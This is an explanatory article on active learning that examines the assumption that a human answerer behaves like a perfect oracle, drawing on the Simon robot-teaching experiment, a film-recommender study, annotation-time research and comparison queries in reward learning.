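# How people react when a learning system asks them questions: active learning queries, human answers and reward learning

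## Active learning and the assumption of a perfect answerer

Active learning is machine learning in which the program chooses the examples it asks about. Most programs that sort or score things learn from examples that come with the right answer, called a label, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. In passive learning, a teacher or a random draw determines which examples the program receives. An active learner starts with a few labels and requests more, one at a time or in batches, for the examples expected to improve it most. Each request is called a query. Statisticians have long studied the same problem as optimal experimental design. The classroom method also called "active learning" is different.

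Selective asking is useful because labels are much harder to obtain than raw examples. Burr Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2010), the first large survey of the field, gives speech recognition as an example. A trained linguist needs about ten minutes to annotate one minute of speech word by word, and nearly seven hours to annotate it sound by sound.

A person usually answers the queries. Active learning theory calls this person an oracle, a term that implies a specific and very simple assumption about how people behave when a machine questions them. From about 2007, several researchers compared this assumption with the behaviour of real annotators, teachers and users. A 2010 experiment in which a robot asked its teachers questions drew wide attention to the objection that people do not behave this way. The same assumption matters in reward learning, where people's judgments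 of a system's behaviour are used to train it.

### The loop

Suppose a company has 100,000 emails and its staff have labelled 20 of them. A model trained on those 20 estimates the probability that each of the other emails is spam. A selection rule then ranks the unlabelled emails, called the pool, by how much their labels would help. The system asks a person to label the top-ranked email and adds it to the labelled set. It then retrains the model, ranks the pool again, and sends the next query. This repeats until the money runs out or the model is good enough.

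Researchers began drawing queries from a pool of real examples partly to make them easier for people to answer. In an older version of active learning, the program composed its own examples. Settles recounts that Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried this in 1992 with handwritten characters, and that many of the program's images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol, which nobody could sensibly label.

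The commonest selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which queries the example on which the current model's prediction is least certain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an example x with possible labels y,

H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to label y and the sum runs over all the labels. Take an email to which the model gives a spam probability of 0.5. Its entropy is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5) − (0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit, the highest value that two labels allow. For an email with a spam probability of 0.9 the sum is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The system therefore asks about the first email. With only two labels, every common measure of uncertainty picks the example whose probability lies nearest to 0.5; with three or more the measures can disagree.

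Query by committee keeps several models that all fit the labels so far and queries the example on which they disagree most. Suppose a crude spam filter counts the links in an email and labels it spam if the count reaches some threshold. The staff have labelled an email with no links as not spam and one with eight links as spam. Eight hypotheses fit these labels, one for each threshold from one to eight. Researchers call this set the version space. If the system asks about an email with four links, four hypotheses predict spam and four predict not spam, so either answer eliminates half of them. Two more queries that each halve the set leave a single hypothesis. An email with seven links would be a worse choice, because seven of the eight hypotheses predict spam, so the likely answer would eliminate only one.

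Realistic version spaces are too large to list, so a program samples a few members as a committee and has them vote. Settles reports that committees of two or three have worked well in practice.

The halving explains why theorists found active learning so attractive. To learn a threshold like the one above with an error rate of at most ε, the number of random labels a passive learner needs grows with 1/ε, while the number an active learner needs grows only with log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is a thousand labels against about ten, ignoring constants. But Settles cites a result by Sanjoy Dasgupta that, in the worst case, active learning does no better than passive learning for linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The gains in ordinary examples can still be large. Settles trained a simple classifier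 to tell baseball messages from hockey messages among 2,000 posts to internet newsgroups. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random selection.

### What the oracle is supposed to be like

The spam filter also shows how much active learning depends on correct answers. Suppose spam actually begins at three links, but the person mistakenly labels the first queried email, which has four links, as harmless. The system then discards every threshold from one to four, including the correct one. It next asks about emails with six links and then five, the person correctly labels both as spam, and the system settles on a threshold of five. It will misclassify every email with three or four links, and nothing in its data contradicts that threshold. A passive learner given a few dozen random labeled emails would probably have received others with three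 or four links, whose labels would have exposed the mistake. Active learning is efficient because it skips questions whose answers can be inferred from earlier ones, but this removes the redundancy that would catch a wrong answer.

Correctness is one of six things that the word "oracle" takes for granted.

- The person always answers. The basic loop has no step for a refusal, a "don't know" or an empty chair. Yet an annotator may get tired or need a rest, as *Single Shot Active Learning using Pseudo Annotators* (2018) points out, and learning then stops until they come back.
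- The person answers correctly, which presupposes that a correct answer exists.
- The person would give the same answer to the same query on another day. A second query about the same example would then be a waste, and standard algorithms never make one.
- Every query takes equal effort. Only on this assumption does a count of labels measure what the labels cost.
- The person has nothing to say beyond the answer. Settles observes that most work gives the query the same form as the thing to be learned: a system that sorts documents shows a document and takes back a category. The person has no way to add that one particular word gives the category away.
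- Being asked does not change the person. The five-hundredth answer comes from the same mind as the first, no more practised, bored or annoyed.

The field's own literature acknowledges that real people do not meet all these assumptions. Settles lists three of them (there is a single oracle, it is always correct, and its labels are free or equally expensive) and adds that they do not hold in many real situations. Fifteen years later, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) give a similar list in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*: each example has one true label, the oracle supplies it without noise, and all examples are equally hard or costly to label. They consider the first assumption the most serious problem. If half of all readers find a comment offensive, 0.5 is the right probability to predict, but uncertainty sampling treats that prediction as a sign that the model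 lacks information and uses queries on the comment.

Researchers soon gave practical problems more attention. The first version of Settles's survey (2009) had sections on labelling costs and alternative kinds of query but none on unreliable answers. The version of January 2010 has a chapter on practical considerations, under seven headings: queries in batches, noisy oracles, variable labelling costs, alternative query types, several tasks at once, changes of model, and when to stop. Settles writes there that researchers had moved from asking whether machines can learn from fewer examples if they ask questions to asking whether they can learn "more economically". In May 2010 he gave a tutorial on the subject, *From Theories to Queries: Active Learning in Practice*, which appears in the proceedings of a workshop in Sardinia, PMLR's *Active Learning and Experimental Design workshop In conjunction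 with AISTATS 2010* (2010). Gruber and colleagues, who date the tutorial to 2011, credit it with an early discussion of batches, noisy oracles and variable costs.

Three of the survey's seven headings (noise, cost and query type) concern the answerer. Under noise, Settles lists open questions close to those in the later user studies, including how a learner should cope with someone whose answers improve with familiarity or worsen with fatigue, whether higher pay buys more careful answers, and what happens when the people who answer are not available on demand. These are engineering questions about how an algorithm might work around a flawed source of labels. No heading covers how people react to being questioned, or whether they would rather teach in some other way.

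Researchers have used active learning despite these problems. Settles cites a survey by Katrin Tomanek and Fredrik Olsson in which 91% of the researchers who had used active learning in large annotation projects said it had met their expectations at least in part. But 20% of the respondents had decided against using it because they doubted it would work in their case.

### Why simulated experiments cannot test the assumptions

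The baseball and hockey experiment involved no annotator. The program looked up each message's label, which was the newsgroup it had been sent to. Much of the experimental evidence for active learning comes from researchers who take a labelled dataset, hide the labels, and let the algorithm request them one after another. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, explain that using live annotators instead is not feasible for most academic groups. They calculate that even a modest comparison, with five selection rules, five datasets, five random starts and ten rounds of queries, requires training 1,250 models. With live annotators, it would also require 125 separate labelling campaigns.

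A file of labels is an excellent oracle. It has a label for every example, returns the same one however often the program looks, and takes the same instant each time. It contains nothing but the labels, and reading it doesn't change it. Datasets do contain mistakes, which can cause problems for an algorithm. But other people made those mistakes earlier, under other conditions, so they can't be used to estimate how often a person errs when an algorithm sends them one doubtful case after another. As Margatina and Aletras note, the cases that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people as well. Curation hides this difficulty further, because the makers of a dataset often collect several labels for each example and throw out the examples on which the annotators disagreed, where a lone annotator would have been least reliable.

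A researcher can make the simulation harder by flipping some labels at random or by counting long documents as more work to label. This tests the algorithm against the researcher's guess about how people err and what takes them effort. Checking the guess itself requires studying people.

Simulation could make active learning look better or worse than it is. Margatina and Aletras set out both cases and lean towards worse, as a hypothesis. They reason that a tidy dataset is so uniform that a random sample of it is already good, which leaves a selection rule little to gain. An untidy dataset contains outliers that an uncertainty-based rule keeps choosing, whereas in a real project someone would discard them. Margatina and Aletras cite work by Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues in which eight active learning algorithms failed to beat random selection at answering questions about pictures because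 of such outliers. For the opposite case they cite *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, in which Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) found that gains with one model and subject did not carry over reliably to others, and suspected that academic experiments overrate the method.

Neither side of that argument has much to do with the answerer. Using a file of labels in place of a real person can bias the results in either direction. It overstates how well active learning works when people would skip a question, get it wrong or tire of answering, and understates it when they could have offered something more useful than a label.

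### Comparison queries

Many tasks have no categories for people to choose from. Scoring is difficult too, because people find it hard to say whether a summary deserves six points or seven, and one person may give seven to a summary that another gives five. Reward learning often uses comparison queries instead, in which a person sees two behaviours or texts and says which is better. The system uses the answers to train a reward model, a program that gives any behaviour or text a numerical score, or reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these scores then guide the training of another system.

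To get from choices to scores the reward model needs a rule that connects them. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form that reward learning uses, the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

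If one summary has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If the question is put to a hundred people, or asked a hundred times, about 73 of the answers should favour the first summary. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

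This answerer is more realistic than the oracle because it can contradict itself and pick the worse option. But its chance of error depends only on the difference in reward between the two options, and follows the same curve for every person, pair and time of day. The person is still assumed to always choose, put the same effort into each answer, have nothing to add, and be unchanged by being asked.

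The formula also causes a problem for uncertainty sampling, because a predicted preference of 0.5 can arise in two ways. Suppose a system has two reward models, and for one pair of summaries the first model scores A higher by 3 points while the second scores B higher by 3. Each predicts its higher-scoring summary with 95% probability, so their average is 0.5, and a person's answer will be strong evidence against one of them. For another pair, both models give A and B the same reward. The average is again 0.5, but here the person's answer will be close to a coin toss. Entropy computed from the average is the same for both pairs, whereas ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained reward models, is large for the first pair and zero for the second. However, ensemble disagreement measures only how the models differ, and a person may still find it hard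 to judge a pair on which they disagree sharply.

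## The 2010 experiment with a robot that asked questions

The 2010 experiment that drew attention to the oracle's shortcomings used Simon, a research robot at the Georgia Institute of Technology with a head, a torso, two arms, and ears that light up in different colours. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach Simon simple concepts with paper shapes, and varied when it asked them questions. Unlike someone labelling a pool of emails, a person teaching a robot across a table also chooses examples, so the robot can learn without making any query, and a teacher with other plans may ignore its queries.

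### The pilot study

The same researchers had already run a pilot with nine people. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz reasoned that a query should help the teacher as well as the robot, because it reveals where the robot's model is uncertain. Seven people taught a version of Simon that made queries, and two taught a version that did not. Simon could not yet speak, so it made a query by pointing at one of the two pieces in front of it, looking towards a group of spare pieces and lighting its ears in a colour. If it pointed at the lower piece, looked at the small circles and lit its ears red, the teacher was supposed to put the small red circle where the lower piece was.

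Five of the seven never realised that these gestures were requests for particular objects. Some thought Simon was pointing at a shape that mattered, or that red ears meant anger. Simon's accuracy averaged 71% after 32 minutes of teaching by these five, compared with 80% after 25 minutes for the two people whose robot made no queries. The two who understood the gestures, one of them only from the third concept on, reached 94% in 20 minutes. With groups this small, none of the differences is statistically significant. Still, the pilot exposed a problem that active learning theory leaves out, because the theory assumes an oracle that always understands the question.

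Both people who understood the queries wanted a more active part in the teaching. One of them cooperated fully, taught all four concepts perfectly, and stopped keeping track of what Simon had learned. When the queries ended, he became sceptical and tested Simon many times. The other thought it inefficient to change one piece at a time. He felt like disobeying the robot, and sometimes did what it asked out of pity. The two people whose robot never asked anything were also dissatisfied. They wished it could ask questions, or that they could ask it what it did not understand. For the main experiment, the researchers gave Simon a voice and added two modes between constant questions and none.

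### The task and the four modes

Simon's table held 24 paper pieces, one for each combination of four colours, three shapes and two sizes. Two pieces, one above the other, made an object, so the teacher could build 24 × 23 = 552 different objects. Each concept was a rule with three conditions. A house had a pink triangle above a square. A snowman had a small circle above another circle. An alien had a green circle above any other green piece, and an ice cream had a circle above a yellow triangle. Other properties, such as the size of the house's triangle, did not matter.

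The teacher built an object and then told Simon that it was a house, told Simon that it was not a house, or asked, "Simon, is this a house?" The question tested Simon, which answered from what it had learned so far. An experimenter entered each sentence by pressing a button and checked the camera's reading of the pieces, so errors in speech recognition and vision did not affect the results. Teachers stopped when they thought Simon had learned the concept or was no longer making progress. Simon's memory was then wiped for the next session.

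Every person taught in all four modes:

- *Silent.* Simon made no queries.
- *Constant.* Simon made a query after every label the teacher gave.
- *Conditional.* Simon made a query only after a label that taught it nothing, or once it could already classify more than 80% of the possible objects.
- *Invited.* Simon made a query only when the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

Cakmak's doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), reports the same experiment and results but gives a different rule for the conditional mode. The rule requires either two uninformative labels in a row or a very low chance that a random example would be useful.

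The silent session always came first and used the house. The session with constant queries always used the snowman, the one with conditional queries the alien, and the one with invited queries the ice cream. These three questioning sessions followed in all six possible orders, with four people in each. Before the first questioning session, the experimenter explained that Simon could ask for one piece to be swapped, and stressed that people did not have to do what it asked.

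### How Simon chose its queries

Simon used query by committee, with the whole version space as the committee. In Cakmak's example, the teacher shows a large pink triangle above a large yellow square and labels it a house. The object has six properties: the colour, shape and size of each piece. Each property may or may not be part of the rule, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit this first object. The teacher then swaps the pink triangle for an orange one and says that the result is not a house. The top must therefore be pink, which leaves 32 rules. A small pink triangle above a small yellow square is also a house, so neither size matters, and eight rules remain. They differ on whether the top must be a triangle, whether the bottom must be a square, and whether the bottom must be yellow.

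Simon can now ask the teacher to replace the bottom piece with a small green square. Four of the eight rules require yellow and predict that the new object is not a house, while the other four predict that it is. Either answer halves the version space, and two more queries of this kind leave a single rule. The algorithm kept the rules that agreed with the most labels, so later examples could correct for a teacher's mistake. The strict halving in the spam filter example did not allow this.

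Some of Simon's queries nevertheless gave it no new information, because it could ask for only one piece to be swapped at a time. Cakmak and her colleagues imposed this limit to make the requests easy to follow. Suppose Simon knows that a house needs a pink top and a square bottom, but not whether the top must also be a triangle. To find out, it needs a label for a non-triangular pink piece above a square. If the table holds a green circle above a yellow circle, both pieces have to change. Simon first asks for a pink circle on top. The bottom is still not a square, so the object cannot be a house under either possible rule, and its label adds nothing. Simon can get the label it needs only after a second swap puts a square on the bottom.

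A teacher could change both pieces at once, and so had a chance to do better than the queries. According to Cakmak's thesis, a teacher who understood the algorithm could teach any of these concepts with five well-chosen examples. A learner relying on its own queries would need seven labels, one for a first positive example and six to halve the 64 rules repeatedly until one remained.

### Learning and ratings

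Without queries, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, meaning that the true rule was the only one left in Simon's version space. All 24 did so with constant queries. These counts and the averages below come from Cakmak's thesis.

| | Silent | Constant | Conditional | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who taught the concept exactly (of 24) | 6 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Final accuracy (F1) | 77.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
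| Accuracy as the teacher estimated it | 88.1% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| Teaching time in minutes | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Control (1 = teacher's, 7 = robot's) | 2.50 | 4.46 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Difficulty (7 = hardest) | 2.92 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| Clarity of what Simon knew (7 = clearest) | 4.08 | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Simon's intelligence (7 = highest) | 4.08 | 5.54 | 5.12 | 5.75 |
| Enjoyment (7 = highest) | 4.92 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 6.04 |
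| Queries per session | none | 6.46 | 3.04 | 3.29 |
| Share of queries answered | n/a | 78.8% | 68.6% | 65.6% |

The accuracy figure is the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the objects classified as houses that really are houses, and recall is the share of the real houses that the robot recognises. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

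If Simon had learned that a house needs a pink triangle on top but not that it needs a square below, it would accept 46 objects, of which 16 are houses. Recall would be 1, precision about 0.35, and F1 about 0.52. Missing this one condition nearly halves F1, and people who taught without Simon's questions left conditions out. Cakmak and colleagues attribute this to teachers' difficulty remembering which combinations they had covered, even among only 552 objects. They found no significant difference in learning between the three questioning modes.

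Teachers spent about a minute less in the constant mode than in the silent one, but the difference was not significant because many kept teaching after Simon had found the rule.

People estimated Simon's accuracy better when it asked questions. After the silent session they overestimated it by about ten percentage points on average, which is harmful because it leads teachers to stop too early. After the questioning sessions they underestimated it by four to six points. But the teachers may not have become much better judges. Their average estimates ranged only from 88% to 95% across the modes, while the true scores ranged from 78% to 100%, so a person who guessed 90% every time would have shown much the same pattern. The teachers were also estimating the percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly, which is not what F1 measures. A robot that rejected every object would classify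 about 97% of the 552 objects correctly but have an F1 of zero.

Constant queries shifted people's sense of control. The average rating was 4.46, significantly higher than in any other mode. That is close to 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people felt they shared control roughly equally with the robot, even though it was trying to choose nearly every example. Several commented that they had felt unnecessary.

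All three questioning modes had higher average enjoyment ratings than the silent one, which one person called "very dull". Only the invited mode's advantage was statistically significant. (The thesis prints that result under the conditional mode, but two columns of the table appear to be swapped.) The constant mode's advantage of about half a point fell just short of significance. The constant and conditional modes had the same average rating, although the constant mode asked twice as many questions. The invited mode asked about as many questions as the conditional one and was rated higher than both. These averages suggest that who decided when Simon would ask mattered more to people's enjoyment than how often it asked.

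Comments on constant queries were divided. Some people liked not having to think, but others said they had turned their brains off or lost track of what they were teaching. One person found the questions annoying. People complained that the questions seemed to come at random in the conditional mode, and that prompting Simon took effort in the invited mode. Cakmak and colleagues printed comments they considered representative, but did not count how many people held each view.

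At the end, each person had to choose between the conditional and invited modes. Of the 24 people, 16 preferred the invited mode because it gave them more control. The other 8 preferred the conditional mode, which they found less effort and better balanced. A split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time if everyone chose at random. Constant queries were not an option, so the vote does not show how many people would have rejected them.

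### Compliance

An oracle always answers, and Cakmak and her colleagues wanted to know how often people do. They defined compliance as the share of Simon's queries that the teacher labelled on the next turn, and believed that nobody had studied it before. They hypothesised that people would answer more readily when Simon asked less or only when invited, since these modes demand less of the teacher and leave them more control.

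The results refuted it. Teachers answered 79% of the queries in the constant mode, 69% in the conditional mode and 66% in the invited mode, even though in the invited mode they had asked Simon whether it had any questions.

The useless queries described above are part of the explanation. In the conditional mode Simon often waited until few informative objects remained, and by then the object on the table was less likely to be one swap away from any of them. Cakmak's breakdown for two modes allows a fairer comparison. In the constant mode about 93% of the queries were informative, and teachers answered roughly 84% of those. In the conditional mode only about 74% were informative, and teachers answered roughly 87% of those. They answered few of the uninformative queries in either mode. People were therefore about equally willing to answer an informative query in both modes, and the ten-point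 gap in overall compliance comes from the mix of queries.

Teachers were evidently good at spotting queries that had no value. Some kept track of what Simon had learned. Others built the object it asked for, but tested Simon on it instead of giving the label, and found that it could already answer correctly. The compliance measure counts such a test as a failure to comply, even though the teacher had done most of what the robot requested. Low compliance therefore includes cases where teachers checked what Simon had learned, as well as cases where they refused or ignored its queries.

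Cakmak and colleagues offer a second explanation. In the conditional and invited modes, Simon asked nothing at the start, so teachers settled into their own plan, and a later query could seem out of place even when it was informative. They suggest that the best query may fit the teacher's strategy as well as the learner's uncertainty. In 2012, Cakmak and Thomaz studied question types to learn what makes a good question, and later designers built robots that order their questions to reduce the burden on the teacher. The second explanation remains a conjecture, since nobody varied the timing of the first query while holding the quality of the queries fixed.

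Even the highest figure leaves about one query in five without an immediate label. An algorithm that relies on an answer to every query would have to cope with these gaps. In the constant mode, about 70% of the queries that teachers left unanswered would have taught Simon something, compared with about 30% in the conditional mode.

### Limits of the design

Because everyone taught in the silent mode first, practice could explain some of the gains in the later sessions. By the time Simon made its first query, each teacher had spent several minutes handling the pieces and working out how to teach a rule. Practice alone probably does not account for the rise from six exact results to between 20 and 24, because the main difficulty was keeping track of many combinations. The fixed order is a more serious problem for the ratings, because enjoyment and clarity rose by only about a point or less,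 and people may have felt more at ease or enjoyed a robot that had started to do something new. The order of the three questioning modes was balanced, so comparisons among them do not have this problem.

Differences between the modes may also be due to the concepts, because each concept always went with the same mode. All four concepts had three conditions, but 28 of the 552 objects were snowmen and only 10 were aliens. Many people said they had rated difficulty by how intuitive the concept seemed. The concepts were especially likely to affect the final choice between modes, because the survey called the two options "ALIEN" and "ICE CREAM". Someone who found aliens confusing had a reason to choose the other session whatever the robot had done. Rotating the concepts among the modes would have removed the problem.

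The sessions were also short. A person in the constant mode dealt with between six and seven queries in five and a half minutes. The baseball and hockey classifier learned from 30 labels, and a large annotation project may require hundreds from each person. Six or seven queries are too few to tell whether people would get more annoyed with repetition or get used to the questions.

The experimenters told people that they could ignore Simon, and their script repeats this for each questioning session. This suited a study of voluntary compliance. The freedom to ignore questions, which paid annotators don't have, probably lowered the share of queries that people answered and may have made constant questions easier to put up with. The survey covered enjoyment and control but not annoyance, so the only evidence of annoyance comes from comments.

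### "Users Are People, Not Oracles"

Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) summarised the experiment in *Power to the People*, an article on how people interact with learning systems. Under the heading "Users Are People, Not Oracles", they write that people found the constant stream of questions "imbalanced and annoying". They also write that the questions worsened people's mental model of how the robot learned, and cite the comments about switching off one's brain and losing track. They conclude that people are not necessarily willing to be simple oracles, and that this breaks a fundamental assumption of active learning.

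The summary mentions the faster learning, in a picture caption, and the loss of control, which the ratings support. The comments it quotes are genuine. It omits that people rated the robot that asked constantly as easier to teach and more intelligent than the silent robot, and at least as enjoyable. It also omits that they answered constant queries more often than any others. The caption refers to a "long stream" of questions, though a session had only six or seven.

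Of the later article's claims, the one about mental models departs furthest from the data. Neither of the original experiment's two measures of how well people understood what Simon had learned shows a decline. People rated their picture of Simon's knowledge a full point clearer with constant queries than with none, although the difference fell just short of significance, and their estimates of its accuracy were closer to the truth. The session without queries always came first, which complicates that comparison. Constant and less frequent queries can be compared without this problem, and their clarity ratings were almost equal, at 5.08 and 5.17. The only remaining support for the claim is a few comments and the man in the pilot who stopped keeping track. In 2010, Cakmak and colleagues wrote more carefully that a robot in control *can* cause a teacher to stop maintaining a mental model. That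 possibility is worth taking seriously, but the later article presents it as a result.

The conclusion that people are not oracles still holds. Unlike an oracle, the teachers left some queries unanswered, judged whether a question was worth answering, and wanted to choose examples themselves.

### The film recommender

Amershi and colleagues also support their account with Guillory and Bilmes's *Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise* (2011), which they say reported similar findings for a film recommendation system developed for Netflix. Cakmak's thesis had already cited the paper as confirming that constant questions can annoy people. Guillory and Bilmes actually built the system themselves, using a public interface to Netflix's catalogue of about 11,000 titles. Most of their paper is mathematics about choosing questions and recommendations at the lowest total cost, and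 the user study is a short section at the end.

Guillory and Bilmes's website asked visitors what they wanted to watch at that moment, with questions about genre, decade, running time, and actors or directors. The researchers compared three versions. The first dropped a film as soon as one answer ruled it out. The second dropped a film only after two answers counted against it, in case one was a mistake. The third used more elaborate rules about which answers were close to each other and which films could stand in for others, and it often recommended a film early, before asking more questions. Each visitor tried all three versions in random order, and the researchers received 59 survey responses.

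Visitors rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. The statement that the site had asked the right number of questions averaged 3.44 for the first version, 2.83 for the second and 2.90 for the third. Several people said that the second version asked too many questions, and one found its questions too similar to earlier ones. People did not think the third version asked too many, so its low score had a different source. More of them complained that it gave poor recommendations too early. All three versions scored between 4.00 and 4.14 on whether the questions were easy to answer.

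These findings resemble the Simon experiment less than the 2014 article implies. Every version of the website asked questions, so the study could not compare being asked with not being asked. Guillory and Bilmes also did not measure annoyance or mental models. They do show that the number of questions can become a nuisance. Their second version asked for extra evidence because people's answers are fallible, and visitors noticed the extra questions and disliked them. This is a trade-off, because a learner that relies less on each answer has to ask more questions, which tries people's patience.

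Several visitors also wanted to be able to answer "Maybe". People deciding what to watch often have no definite answer to give, unlike an oracle, which would never need the option. Guillory and Bilmes explain that the standard theory has trouble with this because, if "Maybe" is always allowed, then in the worst case no question eliminates anything, and an algorithm that plans for the worst case has no basis for choosing between questions. Their own method can treat "Maybe" as noise.

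The Simon data and the website survey support a limited form of the claim that people dislike repeated queries. People like to decide when a learner may ask, some resent a question at every turn, and many lose patience with questions that seem redundant. But Simon's teachers generally preferred a robot that asked questions to one that stayed silent, and neither study shows that people would rather not be asked at all. Neither study lasted long enough to show how people would feel after 500 questions.

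## What a query costs in annotation time

Labelling software can log how long an annotator takes to answer each query. From about 2008, several research groups used such logs to check the assumption that every query takes equal effort. Active learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed, but the people who buy labels usually pay for annotators' time. If an active learner's queries take twice as long to answer as randomly chosen ones, halving the number of queries saves no time.

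### How much answering times vary

*Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (Settles, Craven and Friedland, 2008) analysed four datasets with logged annotation times. Tagging the entities and relations in a news article took 492 seconds on average, labelling an image took 32, and marking up an email signature took 27. Judging whether a sentence was speculative took 7.6 seconds. In every dataset the standard deviation was more than half the mean, so an example one standard deviation above the mean took at least three times as long as one the same distance below it.

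Annotators differed in speed and in which examples slowed them down. When several people labelled the same sentences, the correlation between their times was only 0.26 to 0.33, so one person's times explained only about 7% to 11% of the variation in another's. Some of the remaining variation is noise, such as interruptions. Times also fell early in the work, so practice seems to have outweighed any tiredness at that stage.

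These results show that examples do not all take equal effort to label, but they do not show that active learning wastes time, because no active learner had chosen the examples. If informative examples took no longer than others, the differences would average out over a long project, and the number of labels would still be a fair measure of annotation time. That number understates the time when the selected examples are slower to label than average.

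There is some direct evidence that the queries active learning chooses take longer to answer. *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024) timed 20 student assistants as they identified look-alike animals in about 10,500 photographs. The photographs that uncertainty sampling picked took almost a second longer on average.

Queries can also be slow because they are long. If a program adds up its uncertainty over all the words in a sentence, long sentences tend to get the highest totals. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) ran a simulation in which annotators corrected a program's guesses at the part of speech of each word in English newspaper text. If annotators earned a fixed sum per sentence, uncertainty sampling was the cheapest method by a small margin, and choosing the longest sentences also worked rather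 well. If they earned a fixed sum per word, choosing the longest sentences was worse than choosing at random, and query by committee beat uncertainty sampling. If they earned a fixed sum per correction, random selection was slightly better than every other method.

To estimate hours, Haertel and colleagues used a formula that they had fitted to the times of real annotators:

seconds = 3.795 × words + 5.387 × corrections + 12.57.

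By this formula, a 20-word sentence with two corrections takes about 99 seconds, and one with six corrections takes about 121. A 40-word sentence with two corrections takes about 175 seconds. Dividing a sentence's uncertainty by its length therefore removes much of the bias towards slow queries. The best rule of this kind reached 96.5% accuracy in 77% fewer estimated hours than random selection. But the formula explained only 18% of the variation in the annotators' actual times, so the estimated saving depends on a rough model of how long people take.

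### A live test with two linguists

In *How well does active learning actually work*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) had two people answer an active learner's queries about texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language, and timed every answer. Linguists who document endangered languages label each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning, with its grammatical role. There are too few trained linguists to do this for all the languages that are disappearing, so active learning would need to save annotation time.

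Both annotators were linguists with long field experience. The expert had worked extensively on Uspanteko and was a native speaker of a closely related language. The non-expert had never worked on Uspanteko and used a dictionary. Each labelled clauses chosen in text order (the normal practice), at random, and by uncertainty sampling, which measured a clause's uncertainty as its average entropy per morpheme. Each annotator used every selection method both with and without the model's suggested labels. Even without suggestions, the software listed the labels that the same morpheme had received before.

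This gave six conditions per person. In each round, the linguist labelled ten clauses per condition, and then the program retrained its models. Because the conditions advanced together, practice could not favour one over another. Each linguist completed 56 rounds, or 3,360 clauses. The expert averaged 4.1 seconds per morpheme, or roughly 27 hours of labelling in total, and the non-expert averaged 8.0 seconds, or roughly 51 hours.

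Baldridge and Palmer compared the conditions by how accurate the model was on average over the period, rather than only at the end. Suppose the model averages 50% accuracy with one method and 53% with another. The error falls from 50 points to 47, a reduction of 6%. The table gives these reductions over the first 12,500 seconds of labelling, compared with labelling the texts in order without suggestions. (That is about three and a half hours, though the paper prints 35.)

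| Error reduction | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no suggestions | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Uncertainty sampling, no suggestions | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| In order, with suggestions | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Random, with suggestions | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| Uncertainty sampling, with suggestions | 14.5% | 11.2% |

The expert did best with uncertainty sampling, and the model's suggestions made almost no difference to her. Baldridge and Palmer report that the non-expert did best with random selection and suggestions, but their figures for this period put uncertainty sampling without suggestions slightly ahead. He clearly did badly when uncertainty sampling was combined with suggestions, worse than with random selection and no suggestions.

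Baldridge and Palmer had expected something like this. Uncertainty sampling picks the clauses on which the model's suggestions are least reliable. An annotator who knows the language well can ignore a bad suggestion, but one who doesn't may accept it or spend time checking it.

The experiment supports active learning more than its headline suggests, although critics of the method often find it useful. Without suggestions, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 5.8% for the expert and 6.6% for the non-expert, even though the comparison used actual annotation time and the selected clauses were harder to label. In a simulation on the same language, Baldridge and Palmer also measured how much a poor measure of annotation effort can exaggerate the benefit. Uncertainty sampling reduced error by 7.9% compared with random selection when they counted clauses, but by only 4.6% when they counted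 morphemes, because it tended to choose longer clauses.

Counting morphemes distorted the comparison between the two linguists in a different way. By that count, the non-expert with random selection and suggestions appeared to do better than the expert at her best. But he took about twice as long over each morpheme, so she was clearly ahead when they were compared by annotation time.

The study had only two annotators, so its results cannot separate the effect of expertise from other differences between them. Another non-expert might have distrusted the suggestions and done well with them. Each person also completed each condition only once. Baldridge and Palmer advise against fixed rules for experts and non-experts, and suggest that a system should adapt to the individual. They think coping with differences between annotators may matter more than inventing better selection rules.

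### Benefit per second

A program that can estimate how long each query will take can divide the expected benefit of each label by its expected labeling time, then ask about the example with the highest ratio instead of the most informative one. Suppose one example has an estimated benefit of 0.9 and takes 120 seconds to label, while another has a benefit of 0.6 and takes 30 seconds. The first yields 0.9 / 120 = 0.0075 per second and the second yields 0.6 / 30 = 0.02, so the program asks about the second. In the 120 seconds needed to label the first, the annotator could label four examples like the second, with a total benefit of up to 2.4.

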